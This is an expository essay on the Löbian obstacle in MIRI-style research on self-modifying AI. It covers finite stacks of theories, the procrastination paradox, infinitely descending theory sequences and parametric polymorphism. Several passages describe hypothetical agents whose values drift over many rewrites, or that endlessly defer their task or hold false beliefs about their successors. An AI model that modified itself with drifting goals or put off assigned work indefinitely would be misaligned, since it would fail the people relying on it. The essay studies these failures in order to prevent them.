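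Steinhardt preferred to start from martingales, random processes whose expected future value equals their present value. Fallenstein worked out what this might mean under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Let X(t) be a measure of the AI's quality at time t, between 0 and 1, where 0 is a catastrophe from which nothing recovers. Suppose the AI chooses its changes so that the expected value of X never falls. Then for any later time t′,

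$$P\bigl(X(t')>0\bigr)\;\ge\;E\bigl[X(t')\bigr]\;\ge\;X(t).$$

The first inequality holds because X is never greater than 1. So an AI that starts with X = 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, however many changes it makes. It can take a small risk at any step if an expected gain offsets it.

Fallenstein thought that this mostly restated the problem, because it didn't explain how to keep the expected value from falling. Steinhardt replied that a restatement can suggest methods, such as a rule that the AI may take a risk only if it expects to learn something that reduces later risks. That may be so, but neither of them said what X would measure in an actual AI, and an agent can't use the inequality to save levels until someone does.

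### Lasting until something better turns up

A finite budget of self-modifications can be enough if the agent can use it to find a design with no such limit. Wei Dai raised a version of this idea with Fallenstein. Humans have no built-in solution to the Löbian obstacle, yet researchers hoped to build an AI that had one. Wei Dai asked why the first AI couldn't also start without a solution and find one while designing its successor.

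Fallenstein gave two reasons against leaving the problem to the AI. If the problem would take people years to solve, an AI with about their ability would also take years, so the plan saves time only if the AI is far better than its designers before its first rewrite. And without a solution, the designers could not straightforwardly use mathematical logic to have the AI reason about its successors.

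Neither reason is a strong objection to an agent with 10^100 levels. It can rewrite itself thousands of times before it takes up the problem, and it reasons about each successor in ordinary logic. Earlier in the exchange, Fallenstein had imagined a cruder arrangement in which human operators repair a malfunctioning AI every 50,000 rewrites or so until it solves the problem. But the AI's values might drift before it succeeds, and the eventual superintelligence would inherit the changed values. The stack guards against this because each agent proves that its successor serves the same goal.

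The agent would still have to approve the new design, though, with a proof in the theory it has at the time. A larger n gives it a stronger theory. But no choice of n settles whether there is a design that an agent in the stack could approve and that could then keep approving its equals.

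## The case that any fixed budget is a defect

An agent that starts at $T_7$ can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches $T_0$. Fallenstein and Soares write that this "does not seem particularly satisfactory", though they add that it may point the way to better insights. They wanted an account of how an agent can trust a reasoner as strong as itself, and raising the starting level to 10^100 would allow more rewrites without providing one.

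In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explained the aim by comparing it to chess. A person who can describe a program that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power is still a long way from building Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. But a person who can't describe even the unlimited program is confused about the game and has no hope of building a practical player. Yudkowsky therefore did not accept "real machines are bounded" as an excuse for leaving the unbounded problem unsolved. By that standard, even a huge budget of self-modifications is not a solution. A chess program limits its search depth only because its computer is limited, whereas an agent in a finite stack runs out of levels however fast its computer is.

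### What a full solution would provide

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named four desiderata.

Trust tiles indefinitely when an agent can approve a successor of its own kind, which can approve another, and so on without end.

Reflectively coherent quantified belief concerns statements about all numbers. If an agent can prove that it would accept φ(n) for each number n, it should also accept that φ holds for every n. An ordinary theory T fails this test. Let φ(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that it proves every instance, by considering two cases. If T is consistent, it can check any given number and confirm that the number codes no such proof. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything. But the general statement is the consistency of T, which T cannot prove:

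$$T\text{ proves }\ \forall n\,\Box_T\,\varphi(\bar n),\quad\text{but not}\quad \forall n\,\varphi(n)$$

An agent with reflective trust can examine its own reasoning and endorse it, so reading its own code gives it no reason to rewrite itself. Naturalistic trust extends this trust to sound reasoners anywhere in the environment, including copies, other machines and the agent's own past self. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that naturalistic trust also covers indefinitely tiling trust, since a successor is also a physical system that reasons in a certain theory.

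| Desideratum | How the finite stack does |
|---|---|
| Indefinitely tiling trust | Meets it only until the budget is spent |
| Reflectively coherent quantified belief | Fails for the agent's own theory at every level, though an agent can draw the conclusion for any theory below its own |
| Reflective trust | Fails at every level |
| Naturalistic trust | Fails for copies and peers; meets it for reasoners at lower levels until the budget is spent |

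Only the first row is mainly about running out. This matters because a larger starting level answers some objections to the stack but doesn't affect others.

### Objections that a larger number answers

Every approval that relies on the soundness schema uses up one level, whether the agent is replacing its whole architecture or changing the order in which it searches for proofs. Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving AI to modify itself regularly but usually leave most of its architecture intact, so it would use most of its levels on small changes. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky told Sinick that a self-modification shouldn't force a wrenching change on an agent, such as altering the mathematics it believes in, but in a finite stack even a small edit can force such a change.

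Edits that provably leave the agent's behaviour the same use no levels, but a new search order doesn't qualify, because the agent may then find different proofs in the time it has. The better reply is that using more levels than an edit needs does no harm when levels are so easy to supply. Using the same number of levels for every other edit is inelegant, but it would matter only to an agent with few levels.

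A more serious complaint is that the stack weakens agents that are supposed to be improving. One reader of Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013) thought that only an agent that gets around Löb's theorem can build a reasoner more powerful than itself to work on its task. That is true if "more powerful" means having a stronger theory, but not if it means finding more proofs in practice. A successor at level 6 that runs a thousand times faster will reach many theorems that its parent at level 7 would never find. The standard example of a theorem that $T_7$ proves and $T_6$ does not is the consistency of $T_6$, which the parent can prove and give to its successor as an extra axiom.

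An agent that starts at a higher level can also keep any strength it is known to need. If a task requires level 50, an agent that starts at level 1,050 can still do it after a thousand self-modifications. The theories still get weaker at each step, by an amount that logicians can measure with proof-theoretic ordinals. But for any fixed task and number of steps, some starting level is high enough.

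### Copies, peers and old notes

The remaining objections apply to an agent that has not yet spent a single level, so raising the level doesn't help.

Fallenstein describes an AI that reasons in PA and finds an automated theorem prover in its environment. The AI inspects the machine and establishes that it displays a lemma only after proving it in PA. The machine then displays a lemma that the AI badly needs. The AI can conclude that PA proves the lemma, but not the lemma itself. If it had found the same proof on its own, it would have used the result at once. An agent at level 10^100 has the same problem with a theorem prover at level 10^100.

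*Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, describes two similar cases. In one, an agent short on memory writes a hard-won theorem in a notebook. A week later it reads the entry and infers that it once proved the theorem, but it can't infer from this that the theorem is true. In the other, an agent facing a difficult decision sees an exact copy of itself that has already made the same decision. It knows that the copy takes only provably safe actions, but it can't save time by doing what the copy did.

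Giving the two agents different theories does not avoid the problem. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* proposed a pair of theories that could each prove nearly everything the other could, including the other's consistency, but withdrew the proposal after someone else pointed out that this was impossible. Mutual trust is impossible because trust is transitive. If T trusts T′ and T′ trusts T, then T trusts itself and is therefore inconsistent.

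The agent rejects the lemma even after establishing that the prover works, and it has no doubts about proofs that it checked itself. A reader of *Naturalistic trust among AIs* thought this a problem only in the sense that gravity is a problem when you want to lift something. Because machines make mistakes, the reader argued, a careful reasoner should hold other machines' results, and perhaps its own, with less than full confidence. This is sensible advice about real machines, but it doesn't explain why the agent rejects the lemma.

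A better reply is that some of this distrust is correct. A commenter on *Vingean Reflection* imagined a reliable predictor that tells the agent it is about to take a certain action. If the agent reasons that it takes only safe actions, it will conclude that this one is safe and take it. The prediction then comes true whatever the action was, without anyone having checked that it is safe. The commenter wanted every decision to rest on verification that some version of the agent had actually carried out. In response, the post's author added the condition that the copy must have decided without imitating anyone, or at least that the chain of imitators must have a beginning.

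Fallenstein makes the same point with a story about a mathematician who believes a surprising theorem because her thesis advisor proved it. The advisor's proof was that her own advisor had proved it, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone in the line has carefully checked that the previous person uses the same system of reasoning, but no one has ever proved the theorem. Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that this can happen only in an infinite world, and answered that PA and ZFC can formalise reasoning about infinite worlds, so a theory that allowed the advisors' argument would also allow a proof of 0 = 1.

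Fallenstein concludes that something has to decrease along the line, so that it ends with someone who did the work. In the stack, the strength of the theory decreases, which Fallenstein calls "not satisfactory". The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested counting repetitions of "it is provable that" instead. In Weaver's scheme, the agent takes an action if PA proves that the action is safe, or if PA proves that PA proves that it is safe, and so on for any number of repetitions. Suppose a theorem prover displays a lemma with the number 1584, meaning that the phrase appears 1584 times in front of it. A second prover that relies on the first can display the lemma only with 1585 or more. Following the numbers back leads to a prover that has a proof of the lemma, and all the provers along the way reason in full PA.

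Weaver's idea solves the notebook case, but it doesn't help when the agent knows only that some proof number exists. A parent can't know the numbers of proofs its successor hasn't found yet, so the Löbian obstacle remains.

An agent in a finite stack can get much of the same benefit by holding one level in reserve. Suppose several agents at level 7 agree to publish a lemma, or write it in a notebook, only if they have proved it in $T_6$. Each has the soundness schema of $T_6$ among its axioms and can use it any number of times, so each can rely on the others' lemmas and on its own old notes. For the occasional lemma that needs $T_7$, they would have to include the proof. This removes most of the everyday inconvenience, and it works for any agent above level 0. But no starting level lets an agent rely on everything that an exact copy will conclude and do, so the objection still holds in a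 narrower form than the examples suggest.

### An agent that reads its own code

An agent most often faces the problem of trusting an exact copy when it reads its own source code. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagine an agent at PA+2, their notation for level 2 over PA, that drops level after level in a panic. The agent reads its code and finds a reasoner at level 2, whose soundness it can't prove. It can prove the soundness of a reasoner at level 1, so it turns itself into one. Then it reads its new code, has the same worry, and soon ends up at level 0 without having improved anything. Starting at level 10^100 allows more rewrites, but each time the agent reads its code, it still lowers its level by one.

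Failing to prove that a theory is sound is no evidence that it is unsound. Whether the agent acts on such a failure anyway depends on what its rule treats as the default. If the agent needs a proof for every choice of the program it will run next, staying at level 2 fails the test and moving to level 1 passes it. The designers could avoid this by making the present program the fallback, which needs no proof. Fallenstein and Soares consider that design, which is essentially Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, and warn that it makes the required proofs very hard to find. To approve a change, the agent has to show that the change does at least as well as whatever the present program would go on to do.

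So the designers can prevent the panic, but this makes the agent reluctant to improve, and they still can't give it grounds for confidence in its present self. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* gave a reason to want those grounds. Most designers give a program a built-in rule for how much effort to spend gathering information. The commenter preferred an agent that gathers information because it expects to make better decisions with it. That expectation is a belief about the agent's own later reasoning, which an agent in a finite stack can justify only for a later self at a lower level.

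People seem to manage without any such proof. Yudkowsky's explanation in the same discussion was that humans who looked at their own source code would be too baffled to see a Löbian obstacle in it. The obstacle appears when a reasoner can read a precise definition of its own beliefs, and people don't know exactly what conditions will lead them to believe something. Yudkowsky thought this ignorance brought problems of its own.

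### A starting level chosen from outside

Neither the agent's goal nor its environment determines where in the stack it should begin, so any starting point its designers pick is arbitrary.

Engineers pick arbitrary numbers all the time. Nobody regards the size of a computer's memory as a conceptual puzzle, and a buyer who wants more can pay for it. This reply is good enough in practice, since a designer who is unsure can always choose a much larger number.

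The comparison with memory fails because designers limit memory to save money, and a higher level adds almost no expense. The same argument also shows every level to be sound, so the designers have as much reason to accept level n + 1 as level n. Whichever level they choose, they leave out infinitely many higher levels that they also accept. This doesn't harm any particular agent, but it makes the stack an incomplete description of what the designers consider trustworthy.

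### A belief that the agent cannot share

Fallenstein and Soares wanted an agent to be able to justify a successor by the same argument its designers used to justify the agent. That argument relies on the theory being sound. The designers accept this at every level, but the agent can prove it only for levels below its own. If the designers gave the agent "every level is sound" as a new axiom schema, the agent would have a theory above all the finite levels, and it couldn't prove that theory sound.

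The designers' belief also rests on something unproved, such as the inaccessible cardinal they assume for a stack over ZFC. People act on such assumptions without proving them, but the agent may act only on proofs, so the gap between the designers and the agent is partly due to the agent's rule of action. Under that rule, however, the gap appears with any theory the designers choose, because they will choose one they believe to be sound.

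A different reply is that the gap protects the agent. Fallenstein and Soares ask what would happen if an agent could trust its own theory, and their example is an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each moment it can press the button or wait, and if it waits it will be in exactly the same position at the next moment. Pressing is the fallback:

$$EU(\text{press})=1,\qquad EU(\text{wait})=EU(\text{whatever the agent does next})$$

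An agent that trusts its own theory can argue that its next self will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is just as good. In both cases the button gets pressed eventually, so waiting now does no harm. The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent keeps waiting and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. If the agent reasons in ordinary ZFC, it can't complete the argument, so it uses its fallback and presses the button. They describe the Löbian obstacle as what resolves the paradox in ZFC.

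An agent in a finite stack is in between. At level 7 it can prove that waiting is fine, provided that it hands over to a version of itself at level 6. Each later version can wait too, until the one at level 0 can no longer use the argument and presses the button. The agent can therefore put off the task at most seven times in this way. If an agent doesn't mind delay, a huge budget is worse than a small one, because an agent that starts at level 10^100 could put off the task 10^100 times. All its proofs would be correct, since the button would be pressed after finitely many delays, but no physical machine would last long enough to press it.

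The designers therefore can't solve the problem by giving the agent their own belief. Fallenstein and Soares say that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring the paradox back. The agent can't justify a successor as strong as itself, and no starting level repairs this defect, but the countdown also guarantees that the agent eventually does the work.

### What the researchers did not claim

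Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not predict that this difficulty will block AI. When Sinick questioned their paper's relevance in the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky rejected both that prediction and the idea that their formalism would be good for an actual AI. They used first-order logic, the logic in which PA and ZFC are written, because it has well-developed tools for self-reference, but Yudkowsky called it a poor fit for most real environments.

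Yudkowsky also said that whoever builds a safe AI will have got past the problem by then, and that it was neither obvious nor certain that working on the problem brings such an AI closer. The problem was attractive because it showed precisely where standard methods go wrong. The paper also describes, but does not solve, problems about agents that reason with probabilities and agents with limited computing power.

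These researchers did not know whether the defect matters outside formal proof. A reader of *Naturalistic trust among AIs* suspected that even a tiny chance of error in the theorem prover would make the whole discussion irrelevant. The reply was that the problems might disappear once agents reason with probabilities, but that there was no reason to think this overwhelmingly likely. Fallenstein and Soares had some evidence on this point. A system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs to get around the Löbian obstacle runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do. But that paradox comes from too much self-trust, whereas an agent in a finite stack has too little. In 2015, *Vingean Reflection* left open whether Christiano's system overcomes the Löbian obstacle itself.

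## The case that the countdown can be avoided

An agent in a finite stack runs out of levels because the stack has a bottom. From 2012 on, researchers around MIRI looked for theories that have no bottom, or in which the agent never learns where the bottom is, so that a chain of self-modifications need not stop. Some of these constructions work, in the sense that every agent in the chain can trust its successor, however long the chain gets, but in each one the agent gives up something that the finite stack provided.

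### An endless sequence that collapses

The obvious attempt numbers the theories in the other direction. The first agent reasons in $W_0$, its successor in $W_1$, the next in $W_2$, and so on forever. Each theory has the soundness schema of the one after it:

$$W_n\;=\;\text{PA}\;+\;\forall k\,\bigl(\Box_{W_{n+1}}\,\varphi(\bar k)\rightarrow\varphi(k)\bigr)\quad\text{for every formula }\varphi(k)$$

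The definition never reaches a starting point, since $W_0$ refers to $W_1$, which refers to $W_2$. That alone does no harm. A program that lists the axioms of $W_n$ when given n can refer to its own code, so the sequence exists. Every agent in it trusts its successor, and no agent is the last. But every theory in the sequence is inconsistent:

1. $W_0$ trusts $W_1$, so $W_0$ proves that $W_1$ is consistent.
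2. The definition treats all the indices alike, so raising every index by one turns a proof in $W_0$ into a proof in $W_1$. A proof of 0 = 1 in $W_0$ would become a proof of 0 = 1 in $W_1$, and PA can show this.
3. Therefore $W_0$ proves that $W_0$ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, $W_0$ is inconsistent.

Starting from any other index gives the same result.

Replacing one index with another is not enough to justify the second line, because formulas can refer to theories through code numbers, and the replacement does not change the indices encoded in those numbers. Will Sawin, with help from Benja Fallenstein, proved a theorem that fills this gap. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon 2013) shows that a circular definition of this kind has only one solution. If PA can verify that two sequences both satisfy the definition, then PA proves that they have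 the same theorems, index by index. The sequence that starts at $W_1$ satisfies the same definition as the one that starts at $W_0$, so PA proves that $W_0$ and $W_1$ have the same theorems.

Stiennon reaches the collapse by a shorter route. In a sequence where every theory is inconsistent, each theory proves every formula φ. The schema in the theory before it then yields every φ, so that theory is inconsistent too, as the definition requires. Such a sequence is therefore a solution, and by the uniqueness theorem it is the only one. The uniqueness theorem is proved from Löb's theorem and also implies it, so this is the same obstacle in another form.

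As with Fallenstein's infinite line of thesis advisors, nothing in the definition ensures that any of the agents does the work.

### Trust with a condition attached

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to keep the endless sequence and prevent the collapse, which appears in his 2013 paper with Yudkowsky. It uses ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Let ψ(n) be the statement that the number n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF. Herreshoff's theories trust their successors only on this condition:

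$$W_n\;=\;\text{PA}\;+\;\Bigl[\psi(\bar n)\rightarrow\forall k\,\bigl(\Box_{W_{n+1}}\,\varphi(\bar k)\rightarrow\varphi(k)\bigr)\Bigr]\quad\text{for every }\varphi(k)$$

The condition does not hinder an agent at a particular index. If the index is 12, PA can prove ψ(12) by decoding the number 12 and checking that it does not encode a contradiction in ZF. The theory $W_{12}$ then has the full soundness schema of $W_{13}$. If ZF is consistent, this works at every index.

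The shift in the second line of the collapse no longer works. A proof in $W_0$ may contain the calculation that 0 does not encode a contradiction, and raising the index does not turn this into a calculation about 1. PA can supply the missing calculation for any single number, but the shift has to hold for every index, so PA would need to prove "ψ(n) for every n" as one statement. That is the consistency of ZF, which PA cannot prove. So $W_0$ still proves that $W_1$ is consistent, but it can no longer infer its own consistency from this.

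These theories are consistent if ZF is, but they are not sound. If we add to each $W_n$ the assumption that ZF is consistent, all the missing calculations become available at once, the shift works again, and the enlarged theories are inconsistent, like the naive ones. So $W_0$ alone refutes the assumption, which means it proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF. For each particular number, it also proves that this number does not encode one. These theorems do not contradict each other, because $W_0$ does not prove of any particular number that it encodes a contradiction, but at least one of them is false.

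This gives the agent a mistaken belief about its own descendants. Let N be the supposed first number that encodes a contradiction. At index N the condition fails, the extra axioms become empty, and $W_N$ is just PA. The agent therefore believes that it is N levels up an ordinary finite stack and that its line will end at a successor with no schema left, but no such successor exists if ZF is consistent.

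The mistake can make the agent fail at its goal. The agent from the procrastination paradox, for instance, can justify waiting at every index by handing over to the next. Unlike a finite stack, Herreshoff's sequence has no level 0 at which the waiting stops, so the button is never pressed, although $W_0$ proves that someone will press it. In a simpler example, the agent can take a small prize now or a large one when a computer finds a contradiction in ZF. The agent can prove that the computer will find a contradiction, so it waits for the large prize, which never comes if ZF is consistent.

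Some of what these agents prove is still reliable. Suppose $W_0$ proves that a reactor will never overheat, and a computer can check whether the reactor is overheating at any given moment. If the theorem were false, the reactor would overheat at some moment, PA could verify this by calculation, and $W_0$ would be inconsistent. Since $W_0$ is consistent, the theorem is true. The false theorems all say that something will eventually happen, or are more complicated statements built out of such claims.

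### Trusting only that the next theory is consistent

If consistency is enough for goals like the reactor's, then an agent with such a goal has no need to trust its successor about anything else. Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein built a sequence on this idea at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. As Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines it, each theory has a single axiom beyond those of PA:

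$$W_n\;=\;\text{PA}\;+\;\bigl(\psi(\bar n)\rightarrow\text{Con}(W_{n+1})\bigr)$$

Con(T) is the statement that T is consistent, and ψ(n) now refers to ZFC. As before, PA proves the condition for each particular index, so $W_n$ proves that $W_{n+1}$ is consistent.

The proof that all these theories are consistent takes a detour through the case in which ZFC is inconsistent. Suppose that it is, and that 3 is the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. (The real number would be enormous.) PA can then refute ψ(3), so the extra axiom of $W_3$ is empty, while ψ(0), ψ(1) and ψ(2) all hold. Working backwards from index 3 gives

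$$\begin{aligned}W_3&=\text{PA}\\W_2&=\text{PA}+\text{Con}(\text{PA})\\W_1&=\text{PA}+\text{Con}(W_2)\\W_0&=\text{PA}+\text{Con}(W_1)\end{aligned}$$

The endless sequence has turned into a finite stack, with consistency statements in place of soundness schemas. ZFC proves every theory in such a stack consistent, whatever its height. The rest is short:

1. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then $W_0$ is consistent". Turned around, this says that if $W_0$ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.
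2. Now suppose that $W_0$ really were inconsistent. A contradiction in $W_0$ is a finite object that ZFC can check, so ZFC would prove that $W_0$ is inconsistent.
3. By the first step, ZFC would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent.
4. So if ZFC is consistent, $W_0$ is too. The later theories follow one at a time. If $W_1$ were inconsistent, $W_0$ would prove that fact by checking the contradiction, and it also proves the opposite.

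Each $W_n$ is also sound, because its one extra axiom is true, given that $W_{n+1}$ is consistent, and the rest is ordinary arithmetic. The agents therefore hold no false belief about where their sequence ends. They cannot prove that ZFC is inconsistent, because that is false, and they cannot prove that it is consistent, because $W_0$ would then prove its own consistency. An agent therefore can't tell whether it is in a finite stack of unknown height or an endless sequence.

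Fallenstein remarks that essentially the same trick works without set theory, if ψ(n) is instead the statement that n does not encode a contradiction in $W_0$ itself. If $W_0$ were inconsistent, it would then be one of the theories in the stack that starts with PA and adds the consistency of the previous theory at each step. So anyone who believes that all the theories in that finite stack are consistent already has reason to believe the same of the endless sequence. A designer who would have been happy to start an agent at level 10^100 over PA takes on no further risk by using the endless sequence instead.

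Avoiding the countdown this way restricts the agent's goals. An agent can approve its successor when the goal has the form "at every time, a checkable condition holds". Suppose $W_{n+1}$ proves that an action keeps the world intact at all times. If the action destroyed the world at some time t, a finite calculation would show it. $W_{n+1}$ could then prove the result of that calculation, which would make it inconsistent. The parent knows that $W_{n+1}$ is consistent, so it can accept the conclusion without seeing the proof. Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example, provided that the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before any given time.

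The argument fails for the goal "someone presses the button at some time". If that statement is false, no finite calculation reveals this, and a consistent theory can still prove the statement. An agent in this sequence therefore can't justify waiting by relying on its successor, so it presses the button itself. That is the right choice for this goal, but the agent will also reject a successor that would have found a better moment, since it can't use the successor's proofs about what will eventually happen. A deadline removes this problem because a bounded calculation can settle whether someone presses the button before, say, noon tomorrow, so the agent can accept whatever its successor proves about it.

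Many safety requirements have the permitted form, and most tasks that people set each other come with a deadline, so the restriction is milder than it first looks. But it excludes an agent that is supposed to find a proof or a cure no matter how long that takes.

The successors still get weaker. $W_n$ proves everything that $W_{n+1}$ proves, because the one extra axiom of $W_{n+1}$ has a form that $W_n$ can infer from provability in $W_{n+1}$. $W_n$ also proves that $W_{n+1}$ is consistent, which $W_{n+1}$ cannot prove. But if strength is measured by proof-theoretic ordinals, it eventually stops decreasing, because the ordinal of $W_{n+1}$ is never larger than that of $W_n$ and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. Fallenstein conjectured that the ordinal equals PA's from the start, but had not had time to check.

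The agents' knowledge still has a gap, because PA cannot prove as a single statement that $W_n$ proves $W_{n+1}$ consistent for every n, although a person can verify this for each particular n. If PA could prove it, $W_0$ would be inconsistent. A general theorem imposes the same limit on every computable sequence of this kind.

### One theory with an unspecified number in it

In the approach that Fallenstein had tried out on Professor Quirrell's game in 2012, all the agents in the chain reason in the same theory, so the theory doesn't get weaker from one agent to the next. It contains a new constant K, which stands for an unspecified natural number. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write this constant as the Greek letter κ.

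*How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, the introduction to Fallenstein's second attempt, adds to PA a modified soundness schema. Call the whole theory P. In a form that allows a variable, its axioms are

$$\forall k\,\Bigl(\Box_P\,\varphi(\bar k,K)\;\wedge\;K>0\;\rightarrow\;\varphi(k,K-1)\Bigr)\quad\text{for every }\varphi$$

Any statement P proves about K is also true of K − 1. P nearly proves its own soundness, but replacing K with K − 1 weakens the claim just enough to avoid Löb's theorem.

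To show that P is sound, Fallenstein proves by induction that its theorems are true whichever number K stands for:

1. Let K be 0. Every new axiom has the condition K > 0, which is false, so the axioms are true but say nothing. All theorems of P are therefore true when K is 0.
2. Suppose that all theorems of P are true when K is n, and now let K be n + 1. If P proves φ(k, K), then φ(k, n) is true by assumption. Since K − 1 is n, this is exactly what the axiom asserts. So the axioms are true, and all the theorems with them.

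In the game, a program that uses P accepts another program p only when it finds a proof that p is safe for K steps. Suppose it accepts p. If K is 0, there is nothing to show. If K is greater than 0, then by the axiom p is safe for K − 1 steps, and the program's own decision adds one step, so the program is safe for K steps. P has therefore proved the statement that the program needs in order to accept a copy of itself, so it accepts the copy, unlike AI(7). The proof is short and does not depend on how long the program searches, so the program will also accept a version of itself that searches much longer.

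The theorems of P hold for every value of K, so the designers know that a program that passes the test is safe for any number of steps, and therefore safe outright. The agent can prove only that the program is safe for K steps.

Each value of K is in this sense a hidden finite budget. With K = 7, the theory guarantees seven decisions but not the eighth, much as it would for an agent at level 7. The connection with the stack is explicit in Fallenstein's first version, where replacing K by a numeral n throughout a proof turns it into a proof at level n + 1, so one proof with K in it stands for a proof at every level. Fallenstein borrowed the name "parametric polymorphism" for this from programming languages, where a single piece of code can work for many types of data. The budget never shrinks, because each successor guards against disaster for K steps counted from its own position, and the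 parent needs only K − 1 of those.

Such an agent can't accept a disaster that lies more than K steps away, because it doesn't know K. If an action led to self-destruction after a thousand steps, "safe for K steps" would be false for K = 1000, so P could not prove it, since P proves only statements that are true for every value of K.

The trick requires the agent to express its goal in terms of what happens within K steps, which in practice means a condition that has to hold at each step. This is close to the restriction on Christiano and Fallenstein's sequence. An open-ended goal, such as eventually pressing the button, doesn't fit. A more elaborate version, which Nate Soares wrote up as "Fallenstein's Monster", gives the agent some time before it has to choose a deadline.

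The second drawback is that any theorem of P that does not mention K is already a theorem of PA, since replacing K with 0 in the proof makes the new axioms trivial. So an agent that uses P can't prove that the first six levels over PA are consistent, although an agent at level 7 can. To remedy this in the first version, Fallenstein suggested adding the axioms K > 1, K > 2, K > 3 and so on without end. Any single proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, so they can't produce a contradiction, and the enlarged theory proves everything that any finite level of the stack proves. But no actual number is larger than all the others, so K no longer stands for a number that the designers could name.

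Fallenstein was unsure whether the idea was more than a hack. The proof depends on the rounds of Quirrell's game more than Fallenstein liked, and it might not carry over to agents that compare expected utilities.

### Attempts to extend the trick

Vanessa Kosoy, who wanted to use κ for agents that maximise utility, took it out of the goal in 2014. In Kosoy's version, κ is an abstract number, and the agent can ask a black box questions about it. The agent takes an action once the box has confirmed that κ is greater than some n and the agent has proved that the action achieves the goal if κ is greater than n. The box always answers yes, but the agent reasons that κ is finite and so expects a no eventually. After a no, its successors would have to stop approving successors like themselves. The agent makes the same mistake as an agent in Herreshoff's sequence.

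Kosoy tried to correct the mistake by letting κ refer to an ordinal instead of a natural number. Kosoy hoped that an agent that knew this ordinal was infinite could prove that its line goes on forever. Soares objected that decreasing sequences of ordinals always end, so such a line could be arbitrarily long but not infinite. Kosoy replied that nothing in this construction had to decrease, because the black box adjusted its answers as the chain went on. But the proof failed because Fallenstein's induction replaces K by K − 1, and some ordinals, such as the first infinite ordinal, ω, have no immediate predecessor. Kosoy withdrew the ordinal version and kept the one with natural numbers.

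Kosoy acknowledged that that version is open to the procrastination paradox but did not think this very serious. Excluding goals that can fail without the failure showing at any finite time is enough to avoid the paradox. For an agent with utilities, this roughly means that if pressing the button later and later remains worth 1, never pressing it must be worth at least 1. The button-presser violates this condition. An agent for which the value of pressing halves each day satisfies it and has a reason not to wait.

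Christiano and Fallenstein's consistency statements and Kosoy's black box are reliable for much the same goals, though they have little in common technically. The restriction to those goals therefore seems necessary for an endless chain rather than an accident of one construction, but no one has proved this for all such constructions.

It is less clear whether the K trick always preserves mathematical strength. The December 2013 workshop reports listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) include Fallenstein's note "Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism", so at least one formal version loses strength. Work on the idea later moved towards software. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar studied how HOL, a logic used in proof-checking programs, can reason about itself. According to MIRI's *New paper*, they next aimed to build toy agents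 in HOL that use "model polymorphism", in which an unspecified universe of sets takes the place of the unspecified number. The follow-on project ran into many practical problems because HOL itself first needed further development.

### Doing without a general proof of trust

All of these constructions assume that a parent must prove its successor's reasoning trustworthy. Wei Dai's self-recognising programs, from the discussion under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, need a weaker proof. They form a numbered family, in which higher-numbered members search longer in stronger theories. A member accepts p if it can prove that p never self-destructs and that p accepts only programs that some member of the family would also accept. Number 3 therefore accepts number 4, whose theory is stronger than its own. The proof shows only that p is no more permissive than the family, so trust in p's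 reasoning also depends on the designers' belief in the theories. Yudkowsky was replying to this proposal when he objected that equivalence rules single out self-modification.

Wei Dai then asked whether the problem would arise for an agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Yudkowsky could not picture how uncertainty would remove it. Demski and colleagues take up the possibility that it would, citing Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent does not move to weaker theories, and it has no fixed budget of self-modifications.

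The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. If the agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation, it is enough that the environment doesn't reward or punish self-modification as such, but then the agent has no later decisions to trust. If it decides case by case, the proof assumes that each self-modification changes only one response, and that the agent values its future choice as accurately as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

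## How much mathematics is lost at each step

Every known way of avoiding the countdown has a drawback for the agent, so it matters how much an agent in a finite stack would lose by accepting the countdown. The standard example of a lost theorem, that the successor's theory is consistent, is a coded statement about proofs, and an agent might never need it. Over PA, logicians also know a theorem about ordinary whole numbers that can be proved at level 1 but not at level 0, and they can measure the size of every step.

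### A theorem that level 0 cannot prove

To form a Goodstein sequence, write a whole number in base 2, with its exponents, the exponents of those exponents, and so on also in base 2. Replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with 4, subtract 1, and continue. Starting from 4, which is $2^2$, the next numbers are $3^3-1=26$, 41, 60 and 83. The sequence eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps has more than 120 million digits.

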